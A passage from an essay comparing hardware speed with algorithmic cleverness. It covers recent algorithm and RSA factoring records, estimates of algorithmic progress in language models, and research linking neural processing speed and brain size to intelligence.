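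For sixty years, nobody found a method whose number of steps grew more slowly than n log n. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needed very slightly fewer steps. On 24 November, it published one that needs about n times the square root of log n steps, and a proof that the number of steps cannot grow more slowly for any method that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the limit holds even when a circuit shares calculations among several signals, and that OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model with the work.

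| Points | One frequency at a time | 1965 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 4.5 million |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 5.5 billion |

At a billion points, the 1965 method cut the work by a factor of about 33 million, and the 2026 method cuts it by at most a further factor of 5.5. That figure leaves out constant factors, which matter here because the square root of log n grows slowly. If the new method's constant factor were ten times the old one's, the new method would be faster only for signals of more than 2^100 points, far more than all the world's computers could store. The lower limit also means that only constant factors are left to improve in methods of this kind, so any larger speedup has to come from hardware.

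### The RSA records

Some of the largest recent gains came without a faster chip or a new algorithm. RSA encryption is secure because it is hard to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large public one. The best known method for large numbers, the general number field sieve, uses the fact that a difference of two squares can be factored. For example, 8,051 is 90² − 7², so it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. For a number with hundreds of digits, a program first collects billions of equations between numbers that have only small prime factors. It then solves an enormous system of them to find a combination in which both sides are squares, which usually reveals a factor.

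In 2020, a team used this method to factor RSA-250, a challenge number with 250 decimal digits (829 bits). Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the computation took roughly 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. The team spread the work over tens of thousands of machines for a few months.

The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, an article in Slovak, reports that Lu used no new algorithm. He started from the same open-source software as the 2020 team and moved the heavy parts to GPUs, using AI coding agents to help write and tune the code. The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days over roughly two weeks. It would have cost about $414,000 at market prices,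 but it ran on otherwise idle capacity. Lu estimated that he had made the equation-collecting stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method.

Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing as RSA-250. By that estimate, the old software would have needed about 8,100 core-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 processor cores. GPUs had been common in data centres for years, but they could not do this much until somebody rewrote the software for them.

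Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt the open-source software and factored an 896-bit number, also on idle machines. According to PostQuantum.com, Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. The 2,048-bit keys in common use are still much harder to break. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the difficulty of breaking an 862-bit key at 74 bits, on a scale where each additional bit doubles the work. A 2,048-bit key comes to 107 bits, which is 33 doublings, or nearly nine billion times as much work. A tenfold gain in efficiency covers a little over three of those doublings.

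Ordinary programs also run much slower than they could. The essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a few simple lines of Python that took more than two minutes to multiply two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. A standard library did the same job on the same computer in about 40 milliseconds, more than 3,000 times faster. The speedup came partly from a faster programming language and partly from better organization of the work.

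### Early estimates for AI

In 2013, Katja Grace compared gains from hardware and algorithms in chess, Go, physics simulations, SAT and linear programming with some whole-number variables. She estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. She considered this optimistic, because researchers tend to keep good records of the problems on which they make fast progress.

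Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. By 2019, a network could do so with 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, would have given about an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

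For language models, the standard estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers and others. They collected published results from 2012 to 2023 and credited to algorithms whatever improvement the growth in training computation couldn't explain. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, a total reduction of about 22,000-fold. Training computation grew about ten-millionfold in the same period. Algorithms therefore provided about 14 doublings and computation about 23.

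The amount of computation used in training depends on much more than chip speed. Moore's law gives only five doublings in ten years. Chips designed for neural networks improved faster than that, but much of the growth in training computation came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. When hardware is compared with algorithms in AI, most of the "hardware" side is therefore higher throughput, which companies could buy.

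In 2025, Epoch AI researchers estimated that teaching models to reason at length had improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have, although each answer takes more computation to produce.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Counting all progress that computation can't explain as algorithmic has a serious weakness: it assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption at MIT in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Neil Thompson, who had worked on the 2024 estimate, also co-wrote the paper.

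They started with a small Transformer that had the improvements that became standard after 2017. They removed these one at a time and measured how much more computation the network needed to make equally good predictions. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100, far below 22,000.

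They then trained networks of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. To reach a low standard of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer, and to reach a higher standard it needed 29 times as much. If the trend continued, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. By 2023, when a typical notable model took about 10^22 operations to train, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers would alone reduce the computation needed by a factor of 352.

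The other gain that depended on scale came from the Chinchilla law. Before 2022, developers followed OpenAI's advice to spend most of any extra computation on bigger models and relatively little on more text. The Chinchilla law showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together, and this change was worth another factor of 3.7 by 2023. All the improvements that help equally at every size contributed a factor of only 2.6. Together, all these gains multiply to about 3,360, and the two that depended on scale account for 88% of the doublings.

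The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data or from many small improvements that nobody has measured. It could also mean 22,000 is too high. The economist Parker Whitfill had already argued that the true figure might be about a tenth of that, because the models with the most training computation also tended to be the most efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way. Their largest networks had 29 million weights, and their curves began at about 10^16 operations, a millionth of the 2023 scale. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap with Transformers. But their broader point, that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the comparison, doesn't rely on extrapolation. Suppose a company adds a mixture-of-experts design to a Transformer, which makes it twice as efficient at any size, and then trains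 larger and larger versions. The efficiency of its models rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

This changes what a company with a fixed stock of chips can expect from better algorithms. At about 10^16 operations, the algorithmic gain may have been only about twentyfold, less than Moore's law delivers in ten years. Cunningham and colleagues applied this to AI that improves itself, describing an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises a model's abilities only if the training run is large enough to use it. In that case, AI researchers could greatly improve their algorithms and still have to wait for more computing power to benefit.

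### The same score with fewer tokens

Newer models also need fewer steps when people use them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model did better than o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens. Three months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with 76% fewer tokens. Opus tokens cost two-thirds more, so the saving at list prices was about 60%.

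An early version of o3 scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle, according to an estimate by ARC Prize, which runs the test. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, nearly 400 times less. Chips improve far too slowly to explain such a drop in one year. Better training must account for much of it, although lower prices and practice on similar puzzles probably helped too.

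These savings come closest to cleverness in the sense of results per step, because the newer model reaches the answer sooner on nearly the same hardware. But the company had to do more training to get them, so they come partly from computation done in advance.

### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more and more computation had always ended up beating methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. Chess programs built on human strategy lost to deep search. Early speech recognizers that contained rules about words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that learned from recordings, and the same happened in computer vision. According to Sutton, researchers kept making the same mistake because building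 in their own knowledge is satisfying and helps in the short term, but it later stops helping and can even get in the way. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep scaling with the available computation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that the successes Sutton admired relied on a great deal of human ingenuity. The image-recognition networks of the time, for example, worked well because people had designed them to recognize an object anywhere in a picture without learning it separately for each position. Learning methods also needed far more examples than a child does, and so much computing and energy that only a few companies could afford them. Since Moore's law was slowing, Brooks thought it unwise to count on ever cheaper computation, and he wanted people to judge a method by its total cost.

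Later evidence has favored Sutton on the example that Brooks chose. In 2020, Google researchers applied a Transformer to images after leaving out most of the built-in knowledge about position. It did worse than the older networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. With enough data, the network could learn what people had previously built in. Brooks was right that people still had to invent the Transformer. His worry about cost also looks well founded, now that the power supply limits the largest training runs.

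The two sides disagree less about speed and cleverness than their argument suggests. Sutton advised researchers to look for algorithms that keep improving as computation grows. He did not claim that faster machines make algorithms unimportant. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues fit Sutton's advice well, since the two ideas that provided most of the gain in language models were valuable because they made better use of large amounts of computation.

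### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Progress in algorithms is hard to separate from progress in hardware because an algorithm's value depends on the machine that runs it. A well-known linear programming problem with 29 million variables took 139 days to solve in 2009. In 2019, the same general type of method took 16.5 hours on a better computer. Older methods solve a huge system of equations at each round, which takes a lot of memory and is hard to divide among the thousands of small units in a GPU. *Scaling up linear programming with PDLP* (Lu and Applegate, 2024) describes a method that needs many more rounds, but in each one it mainly multiplies a table by a list of numbers, which GPUs do very well.

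A GPU program based on PDLP solved the problem in 1.7 hours on one chip and in 27 minutes on a newer one. By March 2026, eight of the newer chips solved it in about four minutes, nearly 50,000 times faster than in 2009. PDLP would lose much of its advantage on an ordinary processor, and the older methods would gain little from a GPU, so the speedup can't be attributed to the algorithm or the hardware alone.

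Faster machines also help people find better algorithms. In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson asked why hardware and algorithms had improved at such similar rates. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that researchers can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. His explanation can be tested, because serial speed has nearly stopped growing while parallel hardware is still improving. If he is right, algorithms for parallel machines should keep improving and progress on serial algorithms should slow.

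In AI, the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest one reason why some ideas have to wait for more computing power. An improvement that depends on scale looks modest in a small experiment, and some good ideas might even look worse than the existing method until somebody tries them on a large model. A laboratory with little computing power could therefore have found a better method and discarded it. If so, a shortage of chips would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

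The evidence on how much computing algorithmic discoveries need is mixed. In a 2025 paper, Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined 36 algorithmic innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that researchers could have made about half of them with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or with only eight H100 chips. But the computation needed for the most demanding innovations had been doubling every year.

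## What brains show about speed, size and intelligence

Brains offer another way to separate speed from cleverness, because people and animals differ in both.

### Do quicker people score higher?

Psychologists measure mental speed with tasks that nearly everyone gets right, such as pressing a key as soon as a cross appears on a screen. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. People with higher intelligence scores tended to be faster, but the average correlation was only about 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Speed therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. The correlation was stronger when the task offered more possible responses, rising from about 0.22 with one to 0.40 with eight.

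A reaction time includes the time needed to see, decide and move. *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?* (Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn, 2017) separated these stages by recording the brain waves of 122 adults with scalp electrodes. The participants pressed a key to show which of up to four squares held a cross, decided whether a digit had been in a list they had just seen, and judged whether two letters were the same. They repeated the tasks about eight months later and took intelligence tests in between.

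Each event on the screen produces a series of peaks in the recording. Peaks about a tenth of a second after the event mostly reflect seeing, while those two to four tenths of a second after it reflect attention, memory and decision. Single measurements of a peak's timing are very noisy, so Schubert and colleagues used a statistical model to keep only what stayed the same across tasks and sessions. *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?* (2023) describes a similar analysis of 148 people that compared several ways of processing the recordings.

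| Measure of speed | People | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the quicker of two people is the more intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tests of many kinds, average | 53,542 | 0.24 | 58% |
| Reaction speed, 2017 | 121 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Timing of later brain responses, 2017 | 122 | 0.89 | 85% |
| Timing of later brain responses, 2023 | 148 | 0.49 to 0.78 | 66% to 78% |

The last column assumes that speed and intelligence both follow a bell curve. The lower three rows are not directly comparable with the first, because removing measurement noise raises a correlation.

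Schubert and colleagues concluded from the 0.89 correlation that general intelligence is little more than the speed of higher-order processing. The later range suggests that this was too strong. Their intelligence tests also included a speed component, although the correlation was still 0.83 when they used only reasoning tests. The link may not extend to all kinds of thinking. *The Relationship Between Intelligence, Working Memory Capacity and Information Processing Speed*, a study of 141 people, found no significant relationship between intelligence and the timing of late brain responses while participants were memorizing information.

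In the 2017 study, only the later brain responses came sooner in the more intelligent participants. Their early responses came slightly later than other people's, if anything.

### Speeding people up with nicotine

A correlation cannot show whether speed causes intelligence. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Faster, but not smarter* by giving 47 people nicotine to speed them up. Each person received nicotine through the skin on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. With nicotine, people reacted faster in the digit task and one of the later brain responses came earlier, but their intelligence scores did not change significantly.

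The researchers took this as evidence against the theory that greater speed causes greater intelligence, but the experiment can't rule out a small effect. *Faster equals smarter?*, their conference abstract, reports that nicotine explained about 8% of the variation in reaction times and 5% of the variation in test scores. The effect on test scores just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.078). Nicotine made people only a little faster, so even if speed did cause intelligence, the gain might have been too small to detect in 47 people.

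An earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, had the opposite result, with people scoring higher on a reasoning test when they smoked than when they did not. But people know whether they have smoked, and regular smokers may do worse without smoking, so the 2018 design is more reliable.

Speed and intelligence may go together because both depend on the brain's wiring. Nerve fibres carry signals faster when they are thicker and better insulated. *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020) describes research that followed children and adolescents as they grew up. Changes in their wiring led to faster processing, which led to a larger working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and then to better reasoning. On this account, speed contributes to intelligence slowly, as part of a developing network, so a dose of nicotine could not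 reproduce the effect.

### Quick on easy problems, slow on hard ones

The speed tasks in these experiments take less than a second. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, looked at problems that can take minutes. They analysed the results of 1,176 people on 24 pattern puzzles, which got steadily harder and had no time limit. Each puzzle required working out the hidden rules behind a figure.

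People who solved more puzzles were faster in simple speed tests, but they took longer over the puzzles they solved. The correlation between the number of correct answers and the typical time for a correct answer was 0.72. Some of this correlation could have come from the test's design, because the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row and only good solvers reached the hardest puzzles. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on one puzzle at a time. High scorers solved the first eight puzzles faster but the other sixteen more slowly.

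Guessing might explain part of the remaining difference. A lucky guess takes little time, and people who cannot solve a puzzle probably guess more often, which would make low scorers' correct answers look fast. But the main pattern makes sense without guessing, because a person can take each mental step quickly and still spend longer on a hard problem by taking more steps before settling on an answer.

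To explain the pattern, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to the participant's scans. A connection could excite or inhibit the region at its other end. More excitation relative to inhibition made two regions' activity rise and fall together, and less made their activity diverge. The researchers adjusted this balance for every connection until the model's activity closely matched the participant's brain scans.

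They then linked each model to a small decision circuit, in which two groups of neurons collect evidence for different options and suppress each other until one wins. Strong, poorly synchronized signals from the rest of the brain made one group win quickly, and more often the wrong one. Up to a point, weaker and better synchronized signals delayed the decision and let the circuit take in more evidence. Weaker signals also made the circuit's memory harder to overwrite, which helps someone hold a partial solution in mind but hinders them in a quick task where the information keeps changing.

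Like the high scorers themselves, their models were slower and made fewer mistakes. The strong correlations appeared only in averages over groups of about 30 people. For individuals, the correlation between synchrony in the model and solving time was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences in solving time. The average synchrony measured in the scans was also almost uncorrelated with general intelligence (0.02), so the model explains better why some people are slow than why some are clever. Schirner and colleagues acknowledged that many other mechanisms might fit the data equally well, because each model has thousands of adjustable values.

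### What a time limit adds to a test

How strongly speed is linked to intelligence depends partly on the test. Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman (2022), in *Process differences as a function of test modifications*, trace the disagreement about speed back to the first intelligence tests. In 1905, the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test that gave children increasingly hard questions, mostly without time limits. During the First World War, the US Army had to test large groups at once, so it set strict time limits and told recruits to answer as quickly as they could.

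Tatel and colleagues combined 142 studies, with 26,848 participants, of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a widely used set of pattern puzzles. Some studies used the full test without a strict time limit, and others shortened it, limited the time or both. These changes shifted the test's correlation with perceptual speed, the ability to compare simple symbols quickly, by up to 0.34, and its correlation with spatial ability by up to 0.26. People under time pressure may solve the same puzzles differently, for example by ruling out unlikely answers.

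A time limit also restricts which problems a test can include. A test of single-digit multiplication mostly measures how fast people write, since most adults know the answers by heart. When the psychologist Edward Thorndike asked people to multiply three-digit numbers in their heads, each problem took them six or seven minutes, so a ten-minute test could include only one. Tatel and colleagues also mention an older comparison with running, in which the best sprinters are seldom the best ten-kilometre runners.

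Yampolskiy is therefore right that a faster mind would score higher on most IQ tests, but this is partly because of the tests' time limits. On an untimed test, extra speed helps only if the person uses it to think further.

### The price of a larger brain

Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* compares a honeybee's brain, which weighs about a milligram, with an elephant's, which is five million times larger. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross the elephant's brain. This is roughly the delay we would expect from the difference in size, since a brain's width grows with about the cube root of its volume, and the cube root of five million is about 170.

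A bee's brain has shorter delays than an elephant's, but the bee is less intelligent, so short delays alone do not make an animal intelligent. Like Vinge's fast dog, the bee lacks something that speed does not supply. It still navigates mazes and landscapes about as well as many mammals, which shows that a small, well-organized brain can do a lot.

A larger brain could make up for longer distances with faster axons, the thin fibres that carry neurons' signals, but these need more energy and space. An axon's signal speed grows with the square root of its width, so doubling the width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. A brain that became twice as wide would need axons four times as wide to keep its delays the same. Because each axon would also be twice as long, it would use eight times the energy and take up 32 times the space, in a brain with only eight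 times the volume. The square root rule fits bare axons best. Insulated axons gain more speed from extra width, so the problem is less severe for them.

Axons are thicker in larger brains, but not by enough to keep signal delays constant, and wiring still takes up a growing share of the volume. In most mammals, neurons also get larger and lie farther apart as brains grow. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice.

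Large brains also limit long connections by grouping neurons that do similar work into well-connected local areas and joining those areas with relatively few long fibres. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that this division into many specialized areas, which biologists used to regard as a sign of intelligence, is mostly a way of coping with size and doesn't indicate whether the animal is smarter. Sandberg's hierarchy of fast local groups that seldom exchange results uses the same solution.

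Long connections are valuable because brains have few of them. In studies that Scientific American describes, people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and people with the most direct and fastest communication between areas had the best working memory. The memory result came from only 29 people, and neither result shows that better connections cause higher IQ or better memory.

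Primate brains have a better compromise than those of most mammals, because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons, while among rodents a doubling of brain mass adds only 60% more neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, whereas a rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms.

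The number of neurons in a brain matters less than where they are. An elephant has about 250 billion, according to the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, but about 97% of them are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Its cortex has about 6 billion, compared with about 20 billion in a person's. The neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke compared many species and found that intelligence was most closely related to the number of neurons in the cortex combined with the speed of their activity.

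Neurons can't shrink much further. They produce signals with proteins that open and close like valves, and heat makes each valve open and close at random, so a neuron needs many of them to signal reliably. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single valve opening by accident can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the article, Laughlin said he expected diminishing returns from larger brains rather than a fixed limit.

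### From brains to machines

Computers also face pressure to work locally, but the exact trade-off is different. Signals in metal wires and optical fibres already travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so engineers can't make them much faster. But engineers can use far more energy than an animal can get from food, remove heat in ways a skull does not allow, and replace a design completely, whereas evolution has had to keep modifying the same kinds of cells.

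*Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is slow because this saves energy. The fastest signals in nerve fibres travel about 100 metres per second, roughly a million times slower than signals in a chip. The essay calculates that an artificial brain of the same size running a million times faster would become hotter than the surface of the Sun, so a machine that fast would need to be much bigger.

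The memory limit the essay describes is harder to avoid. A single graphics chip from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a network the size of a brain at the brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store one. Storing the network would take about 1,000 chips, which together could run about 1,000 copies of it at once. The essay argues that, for the same energy, a slow machine with an enormous memory can do more than a fast one with a small memory, because a learner has to store what it has learned. Today's AI services avoid part of this problem by serving many users from one copy of a model's weights.

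Differences between people are a poor guide to what a thousandfold speedup would do, because all human brains have nearly the same design and the fastest people are less than twice as fast as average in most simple tasks. The chess experiments ran one program with different amounts of search, which is a cleaner version of what the nicotine study attempted.
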